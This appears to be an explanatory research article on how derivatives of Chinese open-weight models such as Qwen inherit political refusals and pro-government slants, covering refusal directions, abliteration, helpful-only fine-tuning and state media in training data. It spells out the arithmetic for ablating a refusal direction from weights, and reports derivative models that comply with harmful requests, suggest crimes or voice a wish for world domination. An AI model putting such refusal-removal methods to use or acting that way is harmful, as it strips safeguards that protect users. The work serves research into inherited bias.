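# Where fine-tuned open-weight models keep behaviours from pretraining, and how to probe for them

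## What does an open-weight model carry over from earlier training?

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run, inspect and alter. The weights are numbers, several billion of them even in a small model, and they store everything the model learned in training. Many of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) lists DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 among recent releases, and notes that developers outside China have widely adopted Alibaba's Qwen models.

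People often modify an open-weight model before they use it. They train it on their own documents, compress it to fit on a laptop, or remove its refusals, then publish the resulting derivative model under a new name. Because they start from existing weights, the derivative keeps any behaviour their changes don't affect. That can include how the model answers a question about Taiwan, which someone who only wanted a better coding assistant may never have checked.

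### From random numbers to a derivative model

Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in September 2024, has about seven billion weights, which are random before training. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network a very large amount of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The model can pick up political content at this stage without anyone writing a rule. If most Chinese-language text about an event follows the official account, that account becomes the likely continuation. The developer can also filter facts out of the text beforehand, which leaves gaps in what the model can say.

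Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues next-token training on example conversations. Preference training makes replies the developer prefers more probable than replies it rejects, and reinforcement learning uses a scoring system to reward good replies that the model generates. These methods all start from the pretrained weights and usually change them much less than pretraining did. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) name filtering, supervised fine-tuning and preference training as the common ways to build restrictions into a model. They distinguish these from measures that apply only while a service runs, such as hidden instructions or a second model that screens questions and answers. A person who downloads the weights gets only the restrictions built into the model, so a company's chat website and its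 released model can behave differently.

After release, other people may fine-tune the model further, either by adjusting every weight or by freezing the original weights and training a small addition. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers (about 16.8 million), the addition is typically two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, less than one per cent as many. Their product is added to the frozen matrix, which itself stays unchanged.

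Distillation trains one model on text that another has written, without copying any weights between them. DeepSeek made its seven-billion-parameter R1 model this way, by training a Qwen model on outputs of the far larger R1. The resulting model can inherit behaviours from both Qwen and R1, so an official-sounding answer about Xinjiang could have come from either.

Makers remove refusals either by training the model on examples of compliance or by editing the weights to suppress an internal signal that leads to refusal. Editing the weights uses no new text, so it adds no new facts or alternative framing, and whether slanted answers survive it has to be tested. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, where each weight is rounded to one of sixteen levels. This step isn't meant to change behaviour,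 but it shifts nearly every weight a little.

### Four outputs that share the name "censorship"

In June 1989, Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, while clearing pro-democracy protesters from central Beijing. A model asked what happened in Tiananmen Square that month can withhold these facts in several ways.

| Output | A reply of this kind | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
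| Refusal | "I can't discuss this topic." | Declines openly |
| Deflection | "Let's talk about something else. Beijing has many historic sites." | Changes the subject without declining |
| Slanted answer | "The government took decisive measures to end a riot and protect stability." | Answers, in the terms of a political line |
| Omission | "Students gathered in the square that spring to call for reform. The protests ended in early June." | Gives true statements and leaves out the killings |

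Omission is the hardest to count because every sentence in the reply is accurate. An evaluator needs a list of facts that a fair answer should contain, and has to allow for answers that leave some out only because they are short.

The mix of behaviours differs a great deal from model to model. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) had human reviewers label 128 replies to politically sensitive questions in Chinese, 32 from each of four small models, with more than one label allowed per reply. Reviewers found Communist Party framing in 94% of the replies from Qwen2.5-7B and no refusals. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered accurately 88% of the time and refused 12% of the time. Anyone who counted only refusals would rank Qwen2.5-7B as less restricted than GLM-4-9B. DeepSeek's small R1 model used Party framing in 78% of its replies and made factual errors in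 34%, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini evaded the question in 59%.

That last figure shows why the labels need careful interpretation. An evasive reply may not necessarily come from a political rule, since a small model with weak Chinese may simply have little to say. Two human reviewers also agreed least about evasion. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they reached 1.0 for refusal, 0.79 for propaganda and 0.40 for evasion.

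### Knowledge and the policy that governs it

Here, a model's knowledge means the facts it can produce under at least one prompt. Its policy is the learned tendency that determines whether and how it produces them under a particular prompt. The clearest example in Frank's data is GLM-Z1, another Zhipu model. In English, it gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Poor recall in Chinese would more likely lead to vague or mistaken answers than to refusals, so the difference seems to come from policy.

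This distinction is not always clear. If a developer filtered an event out of the pretraining text, the model has no suppressed answer that removing a policy could restore. If a slant came from lopsided pretraining text, there may be no separate rule holding back a neutral account, because the official account is the one the model learned best. These cases can produce identical outputs, which is one reason researchers also examine what happens inside the network.

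### Inside the network: the residual stream and directions

For every token in a text, the model keeps a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B. This list is the residual stream. It starts as a fixed entry that the model looks up for that token, and then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in models of this size. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the token's own list and those of earlier tokens, so that the list for "it" can pick up content from the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's list separately. Both parts add their result to the list. With some technical steps left out, one layer does this:

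x_mid = x + attention(x and the lists of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each layer adds to the list of numbers without overwriting it, so what an early layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list into probabilities for the next token. The numbers in the list at any moment are the model's activations, which change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed.

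A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a concept or behaviour may vary along one line in that space. The usual way to find such a line is to run the model on two sets of prompts, for instance questions it refuses (set A) and questions it answers (set B), and compare the averages:

v = mean(activations on set A) − mean(activations on set B), scaled to length one

In a three-dimensional example, two prompts in set A give (3, 5, 1) and (5, 5, 1), with mean (4, 5, 1). Two prompts in set B give (1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 0), with mean (1, 1, 1). Subtracting the mean of B from the mean of A gives (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

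Ablation removes whatever part of an activation h lies along v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

The term h·v is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If a new prompt gives h = (5, 5, 2), then h·v = 3 + 4 + 0 = 7. Subtracting 7v = (4.2, 5.6, 0) leaves h' = (0.8, −0.6, 2). The dot product of h' and v is zero, and the third entry is unchanged because v is zero there. Activation steering instead adds a multiple of v, such as h + 5v = (8, 9, 2).

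In the same example, the average of set B has a component of 1.4 along v, so ablation pushes the activation below the level of an ordinary prompt and may disturb more than the behaviour being studied. Cyberey and Evans deal with this by measuring from a reference point, the average activation on prompts that the model neither clearly refuses nor clearly answers. The choice of prompts can also lead a researcher to misread v, because v picks up every systematic difference between the two sets. If set A is all about Chinese politics and set B is all about cooking, v is partly a politics-versus-cooking direction.

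### One direction for refusal, then several

Much later work starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this arithmetic to thirteen open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model they compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions and selected one difference-of-means direction. Ablating it made the model refuse harmful requests less often. Adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusal and does not merely accompany it.

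The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Two of the model families are Chinese, but the experiment did not test political censorship because its harmful instructions came from safety benchmarks. Arditi and colleagues also counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that misses slanted answers.

Later work found that more than one direction can control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for sets of mutually perpendicular directions whose mixtures, in any positive proportions, also control refusal. The mixtures of such a set form a cone, and they found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A difference of means always returns one vector, so its success doesn't show that no others exist.

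Another complication is that models decline requests for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions too incomplete to answer. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. They read this as evidence of distinct directions. It is harder to tell how much the directions share, because for all but one category they subtracted the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless prompts are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5, whatever they represent.

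In their interventions, steering along any of the directions raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. It mainly changed the style of refusal, which ranged from citing a policy to asking for missing information. Removing the safety direction almost ended safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. So one direction can be enough to trigger refusal without being the only thing that sustains it.

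Recognising a harmful request also appears to be separate from refusing it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction just after it. So a model could still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

### Why Chinese models became the test case

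To study inherited political behaviour, a researcher needs to know which topics to test and what a correct answer would be. Chinese models are suitable because the sensitive topics are well known, outside sources document the facts, and, as Frank argues, models respond to identical questions in very different ways. Frank could also pair each question with a similar Western one, such as Tiananmen with the shootings at Kent State University, or Xinjiang with the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. A model that generally avoids discussing state violence should treat both questions in a pair alike.

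Chinese origin alone predicts a model's behaviour less well than one might expect. In Frank's wider screen, 29 of the 38 models with usable results treated the Chinese and Western versions about equally. Four showed a gap of more than 20 percentage points, including Amazon's Nova. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused none of the sensitive questions in English and about 6% in Chinese.

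China also has written rules, so outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with a published requirement. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other state bodies issued *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures on generative AI services, in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Article 2 applies them to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, and exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Article 3 commits the state to giving development and security equal weight, and Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values". Enforcement continues, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports the regulator as saying that Qwen and other chatbot services had tightened their review of training and output content.

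The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, lists content that violates socialist values, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, separatism, and false and harmful information. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and 01.AI helped draft it. Several provisions affect the model's weights. Providers must filter all training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of the listed risks before any further processing, so a filter on a website is not enough to comply.

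The standard also limits refusals. A reference appendix sets a target of at least 95% refusals on one bank of questions and at most 5% on another, which must cover China's political system, image, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs. To meet both targets, a model has to answer nearly all the questions in the second bank, and its answers must not harm the national image. This gives developers a reason to prefer approved framing to refusal.

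The strength of that incentive is uncertain. The American translators of the standard doubt that regulators can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry. The 2025 text also cannot explain Qwen2.5-7B, because Alibaba released the model more than a year before the standard took effect. However, the same standards committee had already published technical guidance on AI safety in February 2024.

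## Do political slants survive when refusals are removed?

Political slants often survive when refusals are removed. In the most direct test so far, a Qwen model already edited to stop refusing gave pro-government answers to more than 90% of questions on sensitive Chinese topics. But when the same researchers trained Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, using English text that didn't target Chinese censorship, those models became less censored. Whether the slant survives therefore seems to depend on how refusals are removed.

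Both results come from *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026), which studies helpful-only models. Developers train or edit these models to comply with every request. AI laboratories use them to measure dangerous abilities, such as hacking, because refusals would hide what a model can do.

### Two Qwen models without most of their refusals

One of the models was an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Abliteration edits the weights to remove a refusal direction v of the kind that Arditi and colleagues found. It changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

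W' = W − v(vᵀW)

After this edit, no layer can write anything along v. The other model was Jinx-32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B whose exact training recipe is not public.

In the discussion under the study, one of the researchers gave censorship rates as pairs such as 93.5 (72.5). The first number counts refusals and pro-government answers together, and the number in brackets counts only pro-government answers. The bracketed number is a percentage of all answers, not just the censored ones. This can be inferred from the abliterated model's figures, 96.5 (96.5). That model no longer refuses, so all its censored answers are pro-government, and a percentage of censored answers would be 100. Subtracting the second number from the first therefore gives the refusal rate.

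| Model | Reasoning | Refused | Slanted | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, original | On | 21.0% | 72.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, original | Off | 20.0% | 79.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, abliterated | On | 0% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, abliterated | Off | 0% | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| Jinx-32B | On | 5.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Jinx-32B | Off | 6.0% | 61.0% | 33.0% |
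| Claude Sonnet 4, helpful-only | On | 0% | 6.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, helpful-only | Off | 0% | 5.0% | 95.0% |

The original Qwen3.5 already slanted most of its answers. With reasoning on, so that the model writes out its working before replying, abliteration ended the refusals, but slanted answers rose by 24 percentage points and the share of answers neither refused nor slanted fell from 6.5% to 3.5%. With reasoning off, abliteration helped a little, raising that share from 0.5% to 8.5%. The Qwen percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 answers per figure. At that sample size, chance could easily explain the three-point drop, but not the 24-point rise.

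After the edit, a user who previously got an open refusal about a fifth of the time would usually get the government's account, with no sign that anything was missing. Counting only refusals would miss this and make the edit look perfect. Both Qwen derivatives often played down human rights concerns and criticism of China, especially when the researchers asked in Chinese.

Jinx's results are harder to interpret because the table has no row for the original Qwen3-32B. One of the researchers wrote that the ordinary Qwen models they tested were already very censored, so Jinx may well be less slanted than the original. But the size of any improvement is unknown, and half of Jinx's answers with reasoning still followed the government line.

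Anthropic's helpful-only Claude models are a useful comparison. Of the three tested, Sonnet 4 had the highest censorship rate, and its margin of error included zero. Removing refusals doesn't seem to make a model give pro-government answers if the original model didn't already tend to give them.

### Training on English compliance

Khursheed and colleagues also made their own helpful-only models from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They first trained each model on examples of compliance with harmful prompts, then used reinforcement learning to reward more compliance. They added maths problems to preserve the models' general abilities. All the text was in English, and this basic recipe included no data to counter political censorship.

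Even so, both Qwen models refused fewer China-sensitive questions, including questions in Chinese. The models also complied with harmful requests that the researchers had translated into Chinese, so the training carried over between languages for ordinary refusals as well as political ones.

The evidence on slanted answers is less clear. The researchers found fewer pro-government answers "in some cases", but they were describing all their Qwen models, including some also trained with anti-censorship data, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from compliance training alone. The overall result for the basic recipe is more informative. The recipe lowered censorship as a whole, which would not have happened if the model had replaced every refusal with a slanted answer, so it must have answered some of the questions acceptably.

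Traces of censorship remained even in models trained to follow a written description of a helpful-only character that included an explicit principle against censorship.

### What might separate the two outcomes

Abliteration and compliance training both started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so the choice of starting model can't be the whole explanation. The most obvious difference is that compliance training trains the model on new text and abliteration doesn't. Thousands of direct, informative replies could teach a model a general habit of answering questions, even if none of the replies mention China.

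The source of those replies may also matter. Khursheed and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on three different models' answers to the same harmful prompts. The source affected how much emergent misalignment followed, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of examples. It could therefore also affect political framing, for instance if a model with little pro-government slant wrote the answers. The researchers could not disclose details of the sources and described this comparison as cursory.

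A second possibility is that training changes more of the model than abliteration does. A reader who had run a week of similar experiments reported in the discussion that abliteration was "quite surgical" and kept the model's original tendencies, although some refusals remained. In the same experiments, supervised training on harmful requests produced fuller compliance but also some misalignment, and much more of it when the example replies sounded obedient or enthusiastic. This would explain why abliteration preserves the slant along with the model's other tendencies. The evidence is informal, and the abliterated Qwen in the main study also had problems, such as agreeing with users who described delusions.

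It is also possible that any further training weakens political refusals. The researchers trained control models on the same amount of harmless data, and those models still rarely complied with harmful requests. This is evidence that further training alone doesn't weaken ordinary refusals much, but political refusals could be more fragile.

Jinx's training had uneven effects. On harmless questions, the model sometimes suggested crimes or expressed a wish for world domination, so the training had clearly changed more than its refusals. Yet after answering a harmful request, it often expressed regret when a user questioned the answer. The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the same, and it also refused many harmful requests outright. In both models, some ethical language from earlier training survived alongside the new compliance, much as the political framing did.

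The researchers also looked for signs of hidden distress in their own versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to detect emotions such as guilt and calm. The guilt probe responded more strongly during harmful answers than during harmless ones, but calm generally remained stronger than the negative emotions, so the activations broadly matched the calm tone of the answers. Regret that a model expresses only when questioned may be a learned response to the questioning rather than something it was suppressing while it answered.

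### The same pattern in Qwen 2

*An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* (Lin, 2024) describes slanted answers replacing refusals. With help from ChatGPT and Claude, Lin collected about 95 questions, mostly in English, that Qwen2-7B-Instruct reliably refused. When asked the same questions in Chinese, the model gave over 80% fewer refusals, but it often lectured the user or gave a nationalist answer.

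One question was about the camps in Xinjiang where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. When asked in English, the model always refused to answer, but when asked in Chinese, it called the camps a lie by people who wanted to disrupt Xinjiang and hold back China's development. Lin then abliterated the model, which cut refusals from nearly 100% to about 20%. The edited model answered in English that the camps were "a complete lie made up by those with ulterior motives" and repeated the accusations from the earlier Chinese reply.

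This is good evidence that the model could produce the slanted answer before the edit. But Lin published examples and did not count slanted answers, so the evidence doesn't show how common they were. Lin also chose the questions because the model refused them, so the starting refusal rate of nearly 100% is a poor measure of how often it refused political questions in general.

Another of Lin's examples concerns the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022. The original model refused to discuss the case in English, and in Chinese it invented a story about a woman in the 1930s who resisted an arranged marriage. The story may be a trained evasion, or the model may never have learned about the case. If the model lacks the facts, removing its refusal can lead it to make up an answer.

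### Company claims and other derivative models

The October 2026 news article *Qwen Political Bias Persists in Uncensored Models* (Mills, 2026) cites tests by the company Hirundo in which nearly nine in ten answers were censored or politically biased. Those tests can't show whether bias remains after refusals are removed, because the model tested was Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with its refusals still in place. Hirundo's own report, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026), gives the figure as 89.8%, compared with 2.8% for a version that Hirundo had repaired.

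Hirundo sells model repair, so it has a commercial interest in both numbers. The same caution applies to Interpretic AI, another company that publishes modified Qwen models. It reported that a targeted weight edit to Qwen3.8-27B reduced the number of censored answers to 113 sensitive questions from 98 to 4. A language model graded the answers, using the single label "censored" for both refusals and slanted answers. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), which summarizes both companies' work, found no outside replication of either's results by 1 November.

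Slants can also survive when developers retrain a Chinese model for an unrelated purpose. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) found that some Chinese models retrained by Japanese companies still gave answers that were politically correct by Chinese standards. This matters because a company that adapts a model for Japanese customers may never think to test its answers about Chinese politics.

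A more recent example comes from decision models, which are small models that judge whether another AI system should answer a question or carry out a task. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, reported Hirundo's tests of decision models that other companies had built on Qwen. On a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted, Perplexity's model rated requests about China 16 points higher than comparable requests about other places. A model from the vLLM Semantic Router project rated them 23.1 points higher.

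Hirundo attributes these gaps to Qwen, but Google's decision model also had a gap, of 5.1 points, so a smaller bias can apparently arise elsewhere. OpenAI's gap was close to zero. If Hirundo's figures are right, an inherited restriction can affect what a system does even when the derivative model never writes a political answer.

### Was the slant hidden, or did the edit cause it?

Slanted answers became more common in the abliterated Qwen3.5, and there are two possible explanations. Refusals may have replaced slanted answers that the model would otherwise have given. Or the edit may push the model away from refusal and towards the next response it learned in training, which on these topics is often propaganda.

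The difference is easiest to see with one question asked many times. Suppose the original model refuses 60% of the time, gives a slanted answer 30% of the time and a fair answer 10% of the time. Slanted answers outnumber fair ones by three to one. If removing refusals leaves that ratio unchanged, the edited model will give 75% slanted answers and 25% fair ones. A figure well above 75% would suggest that the edit itself favours the slant. With r for the refusal rate and s for the slanted rate, the prediction if refusal only hid the other answers is:

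s' = s / (1 − r)

For Qwen3.5 with reasoning on, this predicts 72.5 / 0.79, or about 92%, and Khursheed and colleagues measured 96.5%. With reasoning off, it predicts 79.5 / 0.80, or about 99%, and they measured 91.5%. One measurement is above the prediction and the other is below, so there is no consistent sign of an extra push towards slanted answers. This check is rough because it treats the refused questions as similar to the answered ones. The refused questions may have been more sensitive.

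Lin's Xinjiang example also fits the idea of a hidden slant, since the unedited model already gave nearly the same answer in Chinese. When Lin repeatedly asked the unedited model in English what was happening to the Uyghurs, without mentioning camps, it sometimes refused and sometimes praised the government's policies.

The other explanation is also plausible. *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* describes a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, that refuses questions about Tiananmen, produces propaganda about Taiwan and Xinjiang, and deflects questions about Xi Jinping. An edit that suppresses refusal might push such a model into one of its other trained responses, particularly if the refusal and political directions overlap.

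Abliteration may also change answers that have nothing to do with refusal, if a result reported by another reader of the helpful-only study is reliable. The reader said that an abliterated model became more likely to repeat popular falsehoods on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while a probe still detected the correct answer inside it.

For the abliterated Qwen3.5, a hidden slant is the simpler explanation, because more than 90% of the answers the original model gave were already slanted. Neither explanation fully accounts for the effects of compliance training, which reduced censorship overall and so must have changed some of the answers themselves.

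### An experiment that would tell them apart

A better test would compare answers to the same questions before and after the edit. Researchers could ask the original model each question at least 100 times, in English and Chinese, and record how often it refuses, gives a slanted answer or gives a fair one. They would need many samples because these models' answers can vary between runs. FriendliAI's *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA 3ep*, the page for a modified Qwen model, warns that the same prompt can produce a whitewash, a refusal or the truth, even under settings that always select the most probable token.

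The researchers would then remove the refusal direction gradually, using a strength α that rises from 0 to 1:

h' = h − α(h·v)v

Researchers should calculate the refusal direction, v, from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, so that the method doesn't build a political direction into it. As a control, they could shift the activations by the same amount in random directions. If those shifts also make answers more slanted, the cause is probably general disruption rather than the loss of refusal.

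They also need an estimate of what the original model would write if it did not refuse. They can get one by supplying the first few words of a reply, such as "The main events were", and letting the original model continue. The opening can influence what follows, so they should use several different ones.

| Measurement | If refusal was hiding the slant | If the edit pushes towards the slant |
| --- | --- | --- |
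| Questions the original model never refused | Slanted answers stay about as common | Slanted answers become more common |
| Share of slanted answers among non-refusals as α rises | Stays about the same for each question | Rises |
| Original model given the start of a reply | About as slanted as the edited model | Less slanted than the edited model |

The clearest evidence would come from questions that the original model never refused. The original model already answered these, so a consistent rise in slanted answers would have to come from the edit that removed refusals.

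To examine why compliance training gave a different result, researchers could run a second experiment with three copies of the same Qwen model, trained on identical English prompts. The first copy would learn from replies by an abliterated Qwen, the second from replies by a model with little pro-government slant, and the third from an equal amount of harmless text. If only the second copy became less slanted, the source of the replies would be the likely cause. If slant fell equally in the first two, the habit of answering directly would be a better explanation.

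## Which stage of training did the behaviour come from?

Researchers can test whether a behaviour came from pretraining by comparing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. For example, people often attribute political bias in derivatives of Qwen or DeepSeek to pretraining. If the base model already refuses to discuss Tiananmen, post-training can't be the only cause. If the base model answers well and the finished assistant refuses, post-training is the likely cause.

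So far, these comparisons suggest that the behaviours come from more than one stage. Pretraining text can make a model favour the Chinese government, and that slant can survive later training. Refusals more likely come from example conversations, but at least one Qwen base model seems to have learned from such conversations before its official post-training began.

### Base models that already refuse

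Base models are hard to question because they continue text and don't reliably answer. A researcher can write the start of a sentence, such as "In June 1989, Chinese troops in Beijing", and read how the model completes it. The researcher can also put the question inside the chat template, the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins.

Giving a model the opening of a document to complete and prompting it with the chat template can produce different results. A completion depends on which documents the opening resembles, so an opening in the style of a foreign newspaper tends to produce more text in that style. An accurate completion therefore shows that the model learned the facts. With the template, the model predicts the next turn in a conversation with an assistant, and a base model can only have learned how assistants reply from text that contains such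 conversations.

*What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights*, a 2026 study of Qwen3.5-9B, tested the base model with and without the chat template. The model answered accurately when completing plain text, but inside the chat template it already refused some questions and slanted its answers to others. Conmy (2026), in *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, also found Chinese censorship in this base model, enough to make it a poor starting point for an experiment on how censorship spreads.

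A base model can pick up an assistant's habits in two obvious ways. Since late 2022, people have posted large numbers of chatbot conversations online, including refusals, and web crawls collect them. Developers also sometimes add assistant transcripts near the end of pretraining, in a phase often called mid-training, which makes the later stages of training easier.

For Qwen3.5-9B, the second route looks more likely. Conmy reports that the base model identifies itself as Qwen far more often than other base models, and suspects that Alibaba's post-training transcripts leaked into it. Conversations from the open web would be more likely to teach a model to call itself ChatGPT. The evidence is indirect, since Conmy did not publish the identity tests. But if Conmy is right, a company that builds on the base model to avoid Alibaba's post-training will still get some of that training's effects.

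Base models from other countries refuse too. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane et al., 2024) reports that several base models refused harmful requests, although less often than their chat versions did. A direction taken from a chat model could also raise or lower refusals in its base model, which suggests that post-training strengthened an existing mechanism. The requests were ordinary safety tests and did not concern Chinese politics.

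In a related experiment in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Khursheed and colleagues trained open base models only on harmless maths transcripts. The models also learned to follow instructions on other topics, and some of them often refused harmful requests. The transcripts seem unlikely to have taught them to refuse. The simplest explanation is that the training taught these models to act as assistants, and that they had already learned from pretraining that assistants refuse such requests.

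### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that web text can give a model a political slant. In *State media control influences large language models*, they looked for Chinese state media in training data and then tested its effect on a model.

Researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web crawls, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. About 3.1 million of its 189 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia.

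The share was much higher among documents that mention particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, where between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of all matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

Companies rarely publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for signs of memorisation. They gave each model the first ten words of a distinctive twenty-word phrase from state media and checked whether it could complete the phrase. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the general Chinese web. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the test on newer models and found substantially higher rates.

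To test cause and effect, the team gave extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on relatively little Chinese. One version was trained on government-scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news with similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text with the state-media matches removed. Each version then went through the same standard post-training in English. The researchers asked 144 questions about China in Chinese and compared each answer with that of a model without the extra pretraining. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

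After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Web text and unscripted state news also raised this share, but by less. When asked "Is China an autocracy?" after training on 64,000 documents, the model trained on web text still called China an autocratic state. The one trained on unscripted state news denied it and described a hybrid system, while the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

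This is good evidence that a slant from pretraining can survive post-training that doesn't address it. The size of the effect in real models is harder to judge. The score is relative, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as outright propaganda. The model was also trained on the state news just before post-training, whereas a developer would normally mix such articles into a far larger body of text. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 but acknowledge that they can't tell how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

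News articles also can't explain every kind of censorship. They can teach a model to describe China as a democracy, but they contain no examples of an assistant declining to answer or changing the subject. A base model that refuses must have learned to do so from other text, most likely conversations.

Comparing a model's answers in different languages gives another clue to where a behaviour came from. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China and found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. OpenAI had no obvious reason to train its model to praise Beijing in Chinese, so the training text is a more plausible cause. Waight and colleagues also looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Models generally gave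 more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free.

DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this pattern less neatly. Messing compared nine current models and found that it was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. In the Llama experiment, Chinese news affected answers in English less than answers in Chinese, so DeepSeek's strong slant in both languages suggests that something besides the news contributed. DeepSeek's own post-training is the obvious candidate.

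### Where left-right leaning comes from

The early evidence on American politics also pointed to pretraining. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng and colleagues gave two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, extra pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. The models' responses to statements from a political questionnaire generally moved towards the side whose text they had been trained on, though most of the shifts were small.

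A year later, Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* seemed to point to post-training instead. Most of the 24 conversational models in the study came out left of centre, while a handful of base models scored close to the centre on average. But the base models often answered incoherently, and Rozado treated their results as inconclusive. A model that agrees and disagrees at random will also score near the centre, because its answers cancel out. Before concluding that a base model is neutral, a researcher would have to show that it answers consistently when the questions are reworded.

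For their 2025 paper *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron and colleagues studied OLMo 2, whose developer released all the training data. This let them sample documents from each stage and classify their political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones at every stage, and the pretraining data contained more political material than the post-training data. The model's positions on policy issues tended to match the dominant position in the data, and its leaning was already present before post-training.

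This makes pretraining a likely source of left-leaning answers in OLMo 2. Post-training may also have contributed, because the data for both stages leaned the same way. Separating the two effects would require an experiment like the one on Llama 2, in which researchers change the text at one stage and keep the other stage the same.

### What a student model learns from its teacher

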